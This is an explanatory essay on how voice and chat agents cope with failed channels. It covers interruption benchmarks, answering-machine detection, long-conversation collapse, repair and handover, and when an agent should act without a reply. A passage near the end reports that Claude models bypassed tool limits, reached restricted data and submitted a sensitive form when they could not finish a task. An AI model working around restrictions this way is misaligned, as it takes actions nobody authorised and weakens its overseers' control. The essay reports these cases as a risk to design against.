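Models often recover badly from interruptions even when their record of the conversation is correct. *IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 configurations of audio models on 45 synthetic service calls containing 428 interruptions. Each model received the conversation so far, with its last message cut at the point of interruption, and had to produce the next turn. A second model judged that turn against two to four conditions written for the interruption, such as answering the user's objection. This judge agreed with human judges about as often as the human judges agreed with each other.

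The best configuration, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, met all the conditions 70 percent of the time. GPT Realtime 2, which was best at moving the task forward, did so about 62 percent of the time, and the weakest open model met them 40 percent of the time.

The simplest kind of interruption caused some of the worst results. When a caller says "mm-hm" while the agent is speaking, she means that it should go on, so it should continue from the next word. OpenAI's models did this only 7 to 31 percent of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 models did it 62 to 68 percent of the time, but its newer Gemini 3 models did it only 13 to 32 percent of the time, so newer models are not always better at this. Some models started the sentence again, which is only tedious. Others began a new topic, so the caller never heard the rest of the message. In the bookcase example, the customer's "mm-hm" would make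 such an agent skip the safety warning.

In one IHBench call, an agent phones a woman named Marisol Ortega to arrange a home inspection after a disaster. The person who answers interrupts the opening message to ask why she has to verify her case again, before the agent has asked whether she is Ortega. A transcript cut at the interruption shows that nobody has confirmed her identity, whereas one containing the whole message would make her objection look like an answer from Ortega. IHBench always cuts the transcript correctly, so models probably score higher on it than they would with the faulty transcripts that developers describe.

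### When someone or something else answers

An agent that places a call also has to work out who or what picked up. In *FEND*, Kumar, Agrawal and Sachdeva (2026) studied 1,000 randomly chosen calls made by the voice agents of their company, Observe.AI, and found that fewer than half reached a person. Older detection software reports only "human" or "machine", which was enough for call centres that wanted to save their staff's time. A voice agent also needs to identify the kind of machine, because it should respond differently to each.

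FEND sorts the far end of a call into four classes. Kumar and colleagues trained one part of the system on half of the calls and tested it on the other half.

| Who or what answers | Share of calls | What the agent should do | Correct in the test half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A live person | 48.1% | Carry on | 234 of 241 |
| Voicemail or an answering machine | 44.6% | Leave a message and hang up | 219 of 223 |
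| An AI answering for a person | 6.9% | Introduce itself and talk briefly | 16 of 35 |
| An organisation's menu or recording | 0.4% | Stay on the line | 1 of 2 |

Several detectors run at once on the audio and its transcript. One detects the beep that starts a voicemail recording, and another searches for phrases such as "after the tone". The language model already running the conversation gets two extra tools, one to report a voicemail system and one to report an organisation's recording. The last detector measures the timing of the words, because synthetic speech has much shorter gaps than the speech of people, who pause to think and breathe. After 20 seconds, the system chooses the label with the most conclusive evidence. If no detector has reacted, it assumes a person, so a live person gets the wrong label only when a detector makes a mistake.

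The AI class consists of call-screening assistants, which ask an unknown caller for a name and a reason for calling before deciding whether to connect the call. FEND misclassified 18 of the 35 as voicemail, so the agent would leave a message and hang up on an assistant that might have connected it. The timing evidence is also narrow, because all the screeners seem to come from one product and Kumar and colleagues could compare them only with the 13 percent of people who opened with at least four words.

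Mistaking a person for a machine is usually worse than the reverse. The agent may talk over the person or hang up, and she may miss a medical appointment as a result. Mistaking a machine for a person mostly wastes a minute, unless the agent leaves private details in a voicemail box that the whole family can play back. At FEND's error rates, an agent making 1,000 calls would mistake about 14 people for machines and about 6 machines for people. The free telephone software Asterisk did much worse. On a public set of recordings, it labelled 66 percent of live people as machines, and 30 percent after tuning, because its rules are based on a person saying only a short "Hello?"

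On the public recordings, FEND's accuracy rose from 94.3 percent after 5 seconds to 98.2 percent after 15. In the company's own calls, the beep and voicemail detectors typically needed about 9 seconds. A person who says hello won't wait that long for an answer, so the agent has to start talking before identifying who is there, and its first sentences should contain nothing private.

Even when the "live person" label is correct, the agent may be talking to the wrong person. FEND cannot distinguish a patient from the brother who picked up her phone. The agent has to ask for identifying details, as the housing agent did when it requested a case number, full name and date of birth.

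### When the agent is the silent or broken party

Sometimes the connection works and the right person is listening, but the agent has stopped making sense. Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026), in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, tested five open models that listen and speak at the same time. They played each model one side of 40 long recorded conversations, for up to an hour. One model introduced itself sensibly at the start, but it was repeating "you go back to your normal life" after 6 minutes, fell silent after 9 and produced gibberish after 13.

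All five models eventually failed. Three keep the whole conversation in memory and ran out of space after 5 to 17.5 minutes, and two of these often broke down sooner. The other two, Moshi and PersonaPlex, discard the oldest material to make room, but both eventually produced gibberish in every run. The recordings might have made the failures worse because they could not react to the models, but the results were similar when a language model held a live conversation with the models instead.

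These models fill their memory quickly because they produce output many times a second, even while they are only listening. Moshi and PersonaPlex have room for 3,000 steps at 12.5 a second, or four minutes. After that they discard the oldest entries, starting with the first. Kim and colleagues suspected that the models had come to depend on that first entry because it was always present in training. When the researchers kept it and let all the others be discarded, the gibberish disappeared. Keeping any other single entry did not reliably help.

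Repetition has a different cause. Each word a model produces becomes part of its next input and makes the same word more likely. When the researchers inserted the word "purple" into a model's recent output, the model began to use it, and more insertions led to more repeats. Penalizing recently used words and keeping the first entry reduced the share of runs with repetition over the hour from 65 to 0 percent for Moshi and from 90 to 2.5 percent for PersonaPlex. PersonaPlex still went silent for at least two minutes in 47.5 percent of runs, but it nearly always resumed speaking within another minute.

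A model in this state is poorly placed to detect the problem because it has to judge the conversation from its own damaged output. The harness can more easily detect silence and repetition by counting words per minute and repeated phrases, as Kim and colleagues did. Detecting gibberish requires a second model to read the output. In a check against human listeners, the one they used missed some gibberish but never flagged normal speech. The study did not include GPT-Live or other commercial models, so it doesn't show whether they fail in the same way.

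An agent can also go quiet because its model is still working, because the service that runs the model has died, or because it fails to respond to what the caller said. All of these sound like a dead line to the caller. Some systems in EVA-Bench often failed to respond to short replies and spelled-out words. Three of the most accurate chained systems took more than 5 seconds on average to answer when they had to use a tool.

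*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) gives rules for distinguishing a model that is still thinking from a service that has failed. The harness should have one time limit for the start of a reply and another for gaps within it, with longer limits for models that reason silently. Some services send small "heartbeat" signals while a model works, and the harness should treat these as evidence that the service is still running. After 20 seconds, Joshi's own harness shows the user what it is waiting for and when it will reconnect. If failures continue, it stops retrying after about ten minutes when someone is watching, or after an hour or more when nobody is.

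Joshi also requires the time shown to the user to match when the harness actually stops, but found that this harness didn't meet that requirement. When a service was overloaded, the harness stopped after about 260 seconds while the screen still showed ten minutes. These are one developer's tests of mainly one desktop program, and the numbers don't suit a phone call, where even two seconds feels long to strangers. But the principle still applies. A model that has stopped working can't tell the caller, so the harness needs its own timer and its own way of speaking to the caller, such as a recorded message.

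The table brings together who can detect each kind of failure.

| Failure | The model | The harness | The person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The synthesiser misreads a code | No | Only if it checks the audio | Not until the code fails |
| The caller cuts off a warning | Only if the harness reports it | Yes, from playback | Knows she interrupted, but not what she missed |
| The model repeats itself | Unreliably | Yes, by counting | Yes |
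| The model's service dies | No | Yes, after a time limit | Hears only silence |
| The caller's loudspeaker is off | No | Usually not | Yes |

### The two generals problem

Computer scientists have proved that the agent and the caller can't remove all doubt by confirming each message, then confirming the confirmation. This is known as the two generals problem. Two generals on opposite sides of a valley will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone. They can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends "Attack at dawn" and can't be sure that it arrived. The second sends back an acknowledgement, but he can't be sure that it arrived either.

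No number of acknowledgements can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some plan did guarantee one, and take the version that uses the fewest messages. The general who sends the last message never learns whether it arrived, so he must attack whether or not it did. The other general must then attack even if he never receives it, or the sender might attack alone. The last message therefore makes no difference and the generals could drop it, which contradicts the assumption that the plan used the fewest messages. The only plan left has no messages, and without messages the generals can't agree to attack.

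The proof shows that the two sides can't both be certain, but one of them can be. If the caller says, "Right, I'll fix it to the wall," the agent has strong evidence that the warning reached her (assuming the recogniser didn't hallucinate the sentence), but she can't be sure that the agent heard her reply.

### How much confirmation an appointment needs

Missing the last message does less harm when two sides are arranging an appointment than when they are planning a battle. Somebody may wait at home for nothing, or an inspector may find an empty house, but they can usually arrange another visit. The agent therefore needs only enough confirmation for the stakes, rather than certainty. Clark and Brennan describe the same standard for how people understand each other.

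The housing agent in IHBench sensibly reads back the important details before it books an inspection, then gives a confirmation number and repeats the date and address. If the applicant agrees, it also sends a written confirmation. The consequences of a failed line depend on when it fails. If it fails before she accepts a time, there is no booking and she has no reason to expect one. If it fails just after she says yes, she may expect an inspector whom nobody has booked. If it fails after the booking, the inspector may come when she doesn't expect him. The written confirmation helps most in this last case.

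The procedure's one weakness is that its instructions count the call as a success once the agent has read the details back accurately and given the number, so a call that drops during the final sentence could still pass. A better test would check that the applicant received the information by requiring a response from her, such as repeating the day or replying to the message.

A rough calculation shows when an agent should stop adding confirmations. Suppose, using invented figures, that a spoken confirmation fails to reach 5 percent of applicants, a text message independently fails to reach 4 percent, and a wasted visit costs £80. With speech alone, the expected loss is £4 per booking. With the text message as well, only 0.2 percent of applicants miss both, and the expected loss falls to 16 pence. A £1 reminder call isn't worth making, because it could save at most 16 pence. For a hospital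 scan where a missed appointment does £5,000 of harm, the expected loss after both messages is £10, and the call is worth making even if it reaches only one in five of the people who missed them.

The calculation fails if both messages depend on the same mistake. If the agency has an old phone number, the call and the text both go to a stranger, who may confirm the appointment. An email, or a question that only the applicant could answer, protects against this much better than a second text to the same phone.

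## Asking again, telling the person and handing over

When a listener misses part of what someone said, the two usually fix it within a turn or two. Conversation analysts call this repair, and Emanuel Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Harvey Sacks wrote the classic account in 1977. Speakers sometimes correct themselves before anyone complains, but on a bad phone line they often can't, because they don't know which words went missing. The listener then has to point out the problem, which analysts call other-initiated repair.

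### Open and specific requests

Suppose a caller asks the furniture shop, "Can you move my delivery to Thursday?" and the last word drops out. If the listener makes an open request, such as "Huh?", the caller knows that something went wrong but not what, so she has to repeat everything. If the listener asks the more specific "Move it to when?", she knows that only the day was lost. If the listener guesses "Thursday?", she can just confirm it.

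Specific requests work well on a bad line because the caller has less to say in reply. If the line loses one word in ten at random, her seven-word question arrives whole 48 percent of the time, but a one-word answer arrives 90 percent of the time. Specific requests also show the caller what the agent heard, so she can correct other mistakes.

When an agent asks a caller to confirm what it heard, it should build its question only from words that it received with some confidence. A person who asks "Thursday?" has normally heard something like "Thursday", but a language model can supply a day just because one would fit, and a distracted caller may say yes to it. If the agent received no words with confidence, it should admit that by saying "Sorry, I missed that."

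*CoPrUS* (2024), a paper on adding realistic misunderstandings to test dialogues, points out that a spoken system can repeat itself when the user doesn't hear, but a chat user can already see the earlier message and needs a different kind of help. This assumes the message reached the screen. If the customer's browser dropped it, the right repair is to send it again.

### Errors in older dialogue systems

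In 2003, Dan Bohus and Alexander Rudnicky separated the handling of misunderstandings in spoken dialogue systems from the handling of non-understandings. *DialPort* (2016), which describes a project to connect researchers' dialogue systems with real users, shows how a later system applied the distinction. When an interpretation might be wrong, the system confirmed it explicitly or implicitly. A furniture shop's system could confirm an order explicitly by asking "You want fifteen chairs, is that right?" or implicitly by asking "What colour would you like the fifteen chairs in?"

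Implicit confirmation, in which the agent repeats what it heard as part of its next question, saves a turn. But if the line drops a word such as "fifteen" from that question, the caller can't tell whether the agent heard it correctly, so implicit confirmation is a poor choice for anything hard to undo.

When the DialPort system could not understand the input, its options ranged from asking "can you repeat that?" to giving a reply from an outside chatbot. The chatbot kept the conversation going, but it could also hide the fault, since the user got a fluent reply to input the system had not understood.

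*On the use of expectations for detecting and repairing human-machine miscommunication*, a 1990s study, examined calls to DIALOGOS, an Italian travel enquiry system. When DIALOGOS asked callers to confirm something it had misheard, they very often left out the "no" and repeated their previous words louder. A text transcript does not record loudness. An agent that asks a yes-or-no question and gets a repeated answer should treat the repeat as a correction.

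According to *An Analysis of Dialogue Repair in Virtual Voice Assistants* (2023), people who did not understand early phone systems often said nothing, and the systems tended not to repair the problem. Silence after a question can therefore mean that the question was confusing, in which case repeating it word for word won't help.

More recent assistants also left most of the repair to the user. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) followed people at home for a month and recorded 632 errors. Users started the recovery in 65 percent of these errors, and the assistant did so in 29 (about 5 percent). The users' most common method was to repeat themselves, which often failed. Of 346 errors that compounded as people kept trying, 186 remained unresolved.

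### OpenAI's rules for unclear audio

OpenAI's prompting guide for its voice models tells the agent to ask a brief question if the audio is unclear. The agent should not guess, call tools or spend time reasoning about what the caller probably said.

*Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a paper by Hippocratic AI on its voice agents for patients, gives a reason to follow that last rule even though a strong model could often guess correctly. Many apparent reasoning errors start as input errors, such as a misheard medication or a swapped digit in a blood pressure reading. Better reasoning may only make a model more fluent at explaining why the wrong input makes sense. Hippocratic AI sells these agents, but the argument doesn't depend on how well they work.

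In OpenAI's example, a caller says "Check order three one" and the audio cuts off. The bad agent looks up order 31. The good one says it heard only part of the number and asks the caller to repeat it digit by digit.

The agent should confirm order numbers and similar identifiers even when the audio sounds clear. It should collect one identifier at a time and read each back digit by digit, because reading "83521" as one large number can hide an error. If the caller corrects a digit, the agent repeats the entire corrected number. If the caller's words could mean either 119 or 1-19, the agent asks which is correct. If a lookup finds nothing, the agent reads back the number it used and asks whether any part is wrong before requesting a different identifier.

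The same guide tells the model not to blame the user when a tool fails. Yet its sample phrase for unclear audio is "Sorry, could you repeat that clearly?", which suggests that the caller mumbled. "I lost part of that" would be better, because the caller may have spoken clearly on a line that dropped some of her words.

OpenAI also tells the model not to use the same clarification twice. A second request is more useful if it changes what the caller has to do, for example by asking for single digits or a yes. An agent could obey the rule by changing "Could you repeat that?" to "Could you say that again?", but the caller would still send the same words over the same bad line.

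### What to do after repeated failures

Phone systems distinguish between a no-input event, when the caller says nothing within the time allowed after a question, and a no-match event, when the caller says something the system can't fit to an expected answer. Older phone menus detected no-match events easily because they compared speech with a short list of possible answers. A language model will accept almost any sentence, so the harness has to check the answer, for example by testing whether an order number has five digits.

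After either event, the agent can ask again in a different way, then offer another input method, and finally hand over to a person. Moving on makes sense because each failure makes it more likely that the problem is a lasting one. Suppose that 90 percent of callers whose first answer fails have a passing problem, such as a burst of lost audio, and a repeat works 80 percent of the time. The other 10 percent have a lasting problem, such as an accent that the recogniser handles badly, and a repeat works only 10 percent of the time. With these invented figures, the first repeat works 73 percent of the time. If it fails, the next works 57 percent of the time, and if that fails too, the third works only 32 percent of the time.

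The phone's keypad is a good alternative for numbers. Each key sends a pair of tones that the phone system can decode without a speech recogniser, so an accent or a television in the background has little effect. The keypad is awkward for names and addresses, and it fails if no sound from the caller is getting through. A text message with a link to a form avoids the call's audio, but it requires a mobile phone, a correct number and a caller who is comfortable with forms.

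The table uses the example of a caller whose order number is 31528. The line is dropping some of her audio, and the recogniser confuses "five" with "nine".

| Attempt | What reaches the agent | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Three one five", then missing packets | Says which digits it heard and asks for the whole number, one digit at a time |
| 2 | "Three one nine two eight" | Reads back all five digits and asks whether the third is five or nine |
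| 3 | "Three one five two eight", louder than before | Treats this as a correction and reads back the new number |
| 4 | Silence, with packets still arriving | Asks her to press 1 if the number is right, or to type it if not |
| 5 | No tones | Transfers her to a member of staff |

Asking for the whole number at the first attempt takes the caller a few more seconds, but it gives the agent two versions to compare. Without the first version, "three one nine two eight" would have looked fine. The harness could also check which of the two numbers belongs to an order placed from her phone number. That might identify the right order at the second attempt without asking her anything, although the agent should still confirm before it changes the delivery.

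OpenAI's sample rules hand the caller to a person after three consecutive no-match or no-input events, or after two failed tool attempts on the same task. The three-event rule never applies in the example, because the first attempt is a no-match, the second and third produce plausible numbers that restart the count, and only two no-input events follow. A recogniser that turns noise into "Thank you" would also restart the count. The harness should instead count every attempt to get the order number until the caller confirms it. It is better suited to keeping that count than the model, which would have to work it out from the conversation.

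### The argument for telling the person

An agent can ask a question again without telling the caller that anything went wrong, but she may then go on believing that it heard everything she said. The customer who said, "If it can't get here by Friday, cancel it," thinks the shop heard her condition and will act on it, but only "cancel it" arrived. The harness counted the missing packets, so the agent's side may have the only evidence that half her sentence was lost. Telling her takes a couple of seconds, and if the agent doesn't, she probably won't find out until the lamp fails to arrive.

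This is convincing when the missing words could change what she or the agent does next. It is much weaker when the line drops a greeting or an "um", and an agent that reported every such gap would be tiresome.

The claim that only the agent has the evidence is compatible with the home study, even though users started recovery far more often than the assistant did. People can react only to trouble they notice, and they may not notice any when the agent hears half a sentence and gives a reply that fits. The claim also holds when the fault affects only one direction. A caller whose microphone has failed may hear the agent perfectly and not know that it can't hear her, so "I can't hear you, please press any key" could save the call.

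False alarms are a more serious objection. The detector in the first section's example raised about 50 false alarms in 1,000 turns. If the agent announced a faulty line each time, customers would get annoyed and learn to ignore the real warnings. Better wording can reduce this problem considerably. If the agent says, "I heard 'cancel it'. Did you say anything before that?", a customer who said only those words can answer "no" and carry on. The shop should confirm a cancellation anyway, so the question adds almost no extra work for her.

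An agent can also ask on weaker evidence when the question is less disruptive. If the new wording makes a needless question only a third as disruptive, the threshold for asking before a cancellation falls from the earlier 10 percent to below 4 percent.

A notice such as "You're breaking up" can also wrongly suggest that the caller's phone is at fault, when the problem may be in the network or the shop's own software. People already tend to blame each other for delays on a line. The agent can usually determine what arrived but not what caused the problem, so it should report only what arrived. Advice about the cause can wait until the problem recurs, and the caller must be able to follow it. EMMA asked a woman recovering from a stroke to stop using speakerphone, which she couldn't do.

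Finally, the channel may be too broken to carry the notice. As with the bookcase warning, the transcript doesn't prove that the caller heard it. If she doesn't respond, the agent should use another route, such as texting the number on her account without including details of the order.

### When to hand over and what to pass on

If the earlier steps fail, the agent should hand over to a person, who can often understand what a recogniser cannot. Sometimes it should hand over sooner. OpenAI's sample instructions call for immediate handover if there is a safety risk, or if the caller is extremely frustrated or asks for a human. Developers can set their own thresholds, and they should allow fewer failed attempts when a misheard word could do serious harm.

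Callers also need a way to ask for a person without using the part that is failing. If the agent announces at the start that pressing 0 will reach a member of staff, a caller whose speech the system can't recognise can use the keypad.

The person who takes over needs to know what has happened, or the caller has to start over. OpenAI's guide is inconsistent about this. One example gives the model a handover tool that takes the account number and a reason. But the version that OpenAI trained gpt-realtime-1.5 to use takes no information, and OpenAI advises developers to stay close to the trained versions for reliability. The harness can instead attach the notes itself whenever the model calls the tool.

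Those notes should separate what the caller confirmed from what the agent only heard. In the example above, a good note would read, "Wants to move a delivery. Order number probably 31528, not confirmed. Stopped responding after the third attempt; audio still arriving." A note with only "Order 31528" would present a guess as fact, so the employee would have less reason to check it. The note should also list anything the agent promised.

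A transfer to a human can go through without helping the person. Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposes that health services check whether escalation to a human is feasible when they assess a voice system. Good average results would not make up for failing a critical check. Nobody has yet tested the proposal, which Hussein illustrates with a hypothetical Somali-speaking patient whose system misses a warning sign after surgery. One could extend the example to a system that detects the sign but transfers the patient to a nurse who speaks only English. The software would record a successful handover, but the patient would be no better able to explain what was wrong.

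### When the handover shares the fault

Whether a transfer helps depends on which part of the channel has failed.

| Fault | Does a transfer on the same call help? | Another route |
|---|---|---|
| The recogniser can't handle the caller's accent | Yes, if the person hears the original audio | Keypad |
| The caller's microphone or connection is failing | No | A call to another phone, or a text message |
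| The shop's order system is down | Only if staff have other records | A call back later |
| The agent's phone provider is down | Possibly not, if the transfer needs the same provider | A direct number that bypasses the agent |

The last case occurred in October 2026 at VOXO, which StatusGator's *VOXO Status* describes as a supplier of AI voice agents to retail pharmacies. Pingoru's *AI Agent calls degraded* (2026) reproduces the company's updates. Between 6:30 and 7:15 p.m. US Central Time, some calls handled by the AI agent dropped or could not reach pharmacy staff, and the agent's outgoing calls failed. VOXO traced the problem to an outage at a voice provider it depended on. Its first update appeared at 7:28, almost an hour after the problem began.

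Calls that did not use the AI agent worked normally throughout, so a patient with a direct number for the pharmacy could have got through. Patients who could only call through the agent might have been unable to reach the staff either. The updates don't give the number of calls affected or describe what happened to the patients.

Similar faults have affected other companies. Decagon's *Investigating Voice Degradation due to Twilio / AWS Downtime* (2025) reported trouble transferring calls from its AI agents on 20 October 2025 because of failures at Twilio, which connects software to the phone network. Assembled's *Delays and errors in Voice, reporting and real-time services* (2025) reported that problems at several partner companies made handover from AI agents unstable on the same day. In June 2026, callers to medical practices that use Phreesia's voice agent risked disconnection during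 transfers to staff. Pingoru's *VoiceAI Disconnection Issues* (2026) lists that incident as lasting more than two and a half hours. IsDown's *Voice AI transfers will occasionally drop the call* (2026) records that Podium's agent occasionally dropped a transfer and sent the caller to voicemail. Status pages list only the faults that companies notice and choose to publish, so they don't show how often transfers fail.

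The agent and the transfer to a person are much more likely to fail together if they share dependencies. If each fails on 1 percent of calls and the failures are independent, both fail on one call in 10,000. If a single provider causes all the failures of both, they fail together on one call in 100.

Assembled switched off handover through one partner, Kustomer, while the connection was failing. This was probably better than leaving an unreliable route open, because an agent will send callers to a route that only appears to work. If the harness marks transfer as unavailable, the agent can offer a callback instead.

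OpenAI's sample instructions require the agent to say, "I'm connecting you with a specialist now," as it calls the handover tool, before it knows whether the transfer will work. Elsewhere, the guide forbids the model to report an action as complete before the tool succeeds. "I'm connecting you" doesn't go that far, but a caller will hear it as a promise. The agent could say instead, "I'll try to put you through. If we get cut off, the direct number is on your receipt." The harness should also keep the agent's side of the call open until a person answers, so that the agent can return and explain if nobody does.

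### Agreeing on routes in advance

When all these routes fail, a capable agent may look for another. An agent with access to email, customer records and the web could find the caller's workplace, write to her husband or submit a message through another organisation's website. The agent might be trying to help, but the message could reveal without her consent that she is a patient or a customer in debt.

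Agents sometimes get around obstacles in ways nobody authorised. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models bypassed limits on their tools, reached data behind an access restriction or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most were examples of what the company calls "persistence", in which Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, and the cases it describes were not attempts to reach a lost caller. But a broken channel leaves an agent in much the same situation, unable to finish its task and also out of contact with the person who could tell it whether a workaround is acceptable.

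The shop should therefore decide beforehand which routes the agent may use, and the caller should have a say. Near the start of the call, the agent can ask, "If we get cut off, may I text you on this number?" If the caller agrees, the harness can give the agent a tool that texts only that number. This is safer than giving the agent a general messaging tool and an instruction to use it sensibly, because the agent would have to interpret that instruction when it knows least about what the caller wants.

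Emergencies are the hardest case for this rule. If a patient mentions chest pain and the line goes dead, an agent that stays within its list might lose time that an improvised call to a neighbour would have saved. But a health service can foresee this and give the agent an urgent route to a clinician on duty, who has the authority to call an ambulance or contact a relative. Some emergency will eventually fall outside any list, and following the rule will then do harm. Letting agents improvise would also do harm, and far more often, because most dropped calls are not emergencies and the agent has little evidence to tell which ones are.

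## Waiting, halting or carrying on without an answer

A customer tells the furniture shop that her new oak table has a cracked top and asks for a replacement. The agent books a courier to collect the damaged table on Thursday, then finds that the shop has no oak tables left. It reserves the last walnut one until Friday and asks, "Would walnut be all right?" She doesn't reply to that message or to a follow-up text, and no staff are on duty, so the agent has nobody to ask how to finish the job.

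### Five responses to a missing answer

| Response | What the agent does | Main risk in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Keeps the session open and takes no step that depends on the answer | The answer never comes |
| Pause | Saves the state of the task, closes the session and resumes from the saved point when an answer arrives | The reservation lapses in the meantime |
| Stop and undo | Ends the task and reverses the steps it has taken | She loses a table she would have accepted |
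| Continue on a stated assumption | Acts on the likeliest answer and tells her what it assumed | She doesn't read the message |
| Continue silently | Acts on the likeliest answer without telling her | She finds out when the wrong table arrives |

Halting can mean pausing, or stopping and undoing earlier actions. If an agent has sent a courier to collect a user's only table and then stops without cancelling, the courier will still take the table. Pausing takes more care than waiting because, when the agent resumes, it has to check whether the facts it saved are still true.

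An agent can also continue without treating the missing answer as a problem. In one test from *HoosierHelp* (2026), a benchmark about finding social services, a user in Brazil, Indiana, asks for housing help and tells the agent to hurry. GPT-4.1-mini should have left the optional search fields empty. Instead it searched for help available on Monday at noon in a county called Yigo, though the user had mentioned neither the time nor the county, and it recommended the wrong service.

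OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls for an agent with incomplete instructions to fill in the details itself while carefully controlling its real-world effects. An agent can reasonably choose the wording of a courier's note, but not the wood for a table, which the customer will care about.

### Why silence is not approval

A person can't approve a request that hasn't reached her. When the channel may be broken, the agent has no evidence that its request arrived, so it can't treat her silence as a response and doesn't have her approval.

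Silence sometimes counts as consent. When the chair of a meeting asks for objections and nobody speaks, the motion passes, because the people in the room know the convention, heard the question and could have objected. If the channel is broken, the customer may not have received the question or been able to object, and may never have agreed to treat silence as consent.

A customer's silence is some evidence of what she wants, but the worse the channel, the less the agent can learn from it. As an invented example, suppose that 80 percent of customers would accept walnut, that half of those don't bother to reply when asked, and that only 5 percent of those who would object stay silent. If the question certainly arrived, silence raises the chance that she would accept from 80 to about 98 percent. If it certainly didn't arrive, everyone is silent and the chance stays at 80 percent. If it had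 an even chance of arriving, silence raises the chance to about 85 percent.

Even if the agent predicts with 98 percent confidence that she would agree, she has not yet agreed. The prediction may help the agent decide whether a risk is worth taking, but the agent should not record that she agreed.

Silence is not a refusal either, although software often treats it as one. Joshi describes three ways to handle an approval request that nobody answers: deny it after a time limit, wait forever, or wait and send one reminder. Denying it avoids a stalled task, but it answers for the person just as approving it would. Joshi observed this choice in five harnesses, four of which waited without a limit. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling agents in companies, lets an organisation choose whether a request that times out ends the action or puts it on hold. The action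 does not go ahead in either case. A hold is better for the customer with the cracked table, because an agent that recorded "declined" might release the walnut table and not ask again.

*AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a useful way to track unanswered questions between AI agents that divide a task. When an agent has to wait for a reply, the software stores the original question, who should answer it, what is still missing and how to continue. An acknowledgement shows only that the recipient saw the message, so it doesn't end the wait. The reply has to refer to that specific question. If time runs out, the question stays open and usually goes to a supervising agent. Work can sometimes continue, but the software keeps a record that the result is missing and never marks it as accepted.

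Before waiting, AutoSwarm also checks that the recipient can answer without first needing the asker's work. A shop's agent needs the same check, because if the customer is waiting for a photo of the walnut table while the agent waits for her decision, neither will act. Li and colleagues tested AutoSwarm as a whole, on programming, planning and finance tasks, so their results don't show how much the rule about expired waits contributes.

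### Approval in advance, reversible steps and harmful halts

Suppose the customer had written at the start, "If you're out of oak, walnut is fine." The agent could then order walnut without a reply, because she has already approved it. But that approval wouldn't cover a walnut table that costs £200 more. Joshi gives software permissions a similar limit. A standing permission to run a command outside the protected environment applies only to that exact command, and the harness saves permissions in a file that the model can't change. A customer's advance approval should likewise state the product, the highest price and an expiry date.

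She might also agree to an arrangement such as "If I don't hear from you by six, I'll order walnut." Her silence then counts as approval because she agreed that it would. But this only works if she can object before six, so if the chat service fails at five, the agent should extend the deadline.

Reversible steps often need no separate approval. The customer asked for a replacement, and holding a table for two days is an ordinary part of finding one. Some developers write this rule into an agent's instructions. Milco's *Proceed Without Asking* quotes a passage that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gave as part of its own instructions, though a model's account of its instructions may be inaccurate. The passage tells the agent to proceed with reversible actions that follow from the request, and to stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope. Milco objects that it also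 tells the agent that the user isn't watching and can't answer, which was false. An agent with that instruction treats every channel as broken and skips questions the user could have answered.

Agents also need to be careful about which actions they treat as reversible. A shop can release a reserved table, but if it was the last one, another customer may have already bought elsewhere. A refund takes several days to arrive. An agent can't recall an email once somebody has read it.

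Stopping can do harm. Suppose the customer has approved a payment of £60 for the walnut table, and the agent loses its connection to the payment service after sending the request. The agent may charge her twice if it resends the request, or keep her £60 and send nothing if it abandons the order. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) deals with the same uncertainty in software that checks whether an agent may take an action. The software repeats a request if the connection never opened or the server reported an error, but not if the request timed out after it was sent, because the server may already have recorded a decision. Every request carries a unique label, called an idempotency key, so the server can recognise a repeat and return the stored answer instead of acting again.

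The shop's agent should use the label to look up the payment. It should complete the order if the charge went through, and can safely pause if not. Neither step relies on the customer's silence, because she approved the payment before the connection failed.

The decision is harder when the caller may be in danger. Suppose a tenant tells her landlord's phone agent that she smells gas, then stops answering before she has approved an emergency visit. Waiting for her approval could kill her, so the agent should send an engineer through whatever emergency route the landlord set up beforehand. It should also record that nobody confirmed the visit, because the danger justifies acting without her approval but doesn't mean she gave it.

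### Weighing a mistake against a delay

Where the person's request leaves some discretion, the agent can compare the expected harm of continuing with that of halting, as it can when deciding whether to ask a question. Let *p* be the chance that its assumption is wrong, *C* the harm from continuing if it is, and *D* the harm from the delay if the agent halts. The agent should continue only if *pC* is less than *D*.

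Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of making a mistake if it continues without an answer, and halting causes a delay that costs £5. If the mistake is irreversible and costs £500, the expected cost of continuing is 0.10 × £500 = £50, ten times the cost of the delay, so the agent should halt. If the agent can reverse the mistake for £10, the expected cost is only £1, so it should continue and flag its assumption. With a 10 percent chance of error, halting and continuing have the same expected cost when a mistake costs £50. For the £500 mistake, the agent would need to be more than 99 percent sure before it continued.

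The calculation depends on the flag, because a mistake is cheap to reverse only if somebody notices it in time. If reversing it costs £10 this week but £200 after the table has been delivered and used, and there is a 30 percent chance that the customer doesn't see the flag, the average cost of a mistake is 0.7 × £10 + 0.3 × £200 = £67. The expected cost of continuing is then £6.70, and the agent should halt. The flag may not get through a broken channel either, so the agent should also leave it where staff will find it.

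The shop may bear the £5 cost of a delay, while the customer bears most of the £500 cost of a mistake. If the developer counts only the shop's costs, the agent will carry on without an answer too often.

The agent should count only the delay still to come, since halting can't recover time already lost. But the longer the customer has been silent, the longer she is likely to stay away. If each further hour costs £5 and the agent expects to wait 20 hours, the delay will cost £100, which now makes the £500 mistake worth risking. The rule therefore can't replace the customer's approval. It can help an agent choose among actions she has already authorised, but without that limit, a long enough silence would let the agent buy anything.

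An agent that decides to halt can then pause, undo what it has done, or do both in turn. In the example, it should pause now and keep the walnut table until Friday, but cancel the courier on Wednesday evening if the customer hasn't replied, so that she isn't left without a table.

### Asking someone who is rarely available

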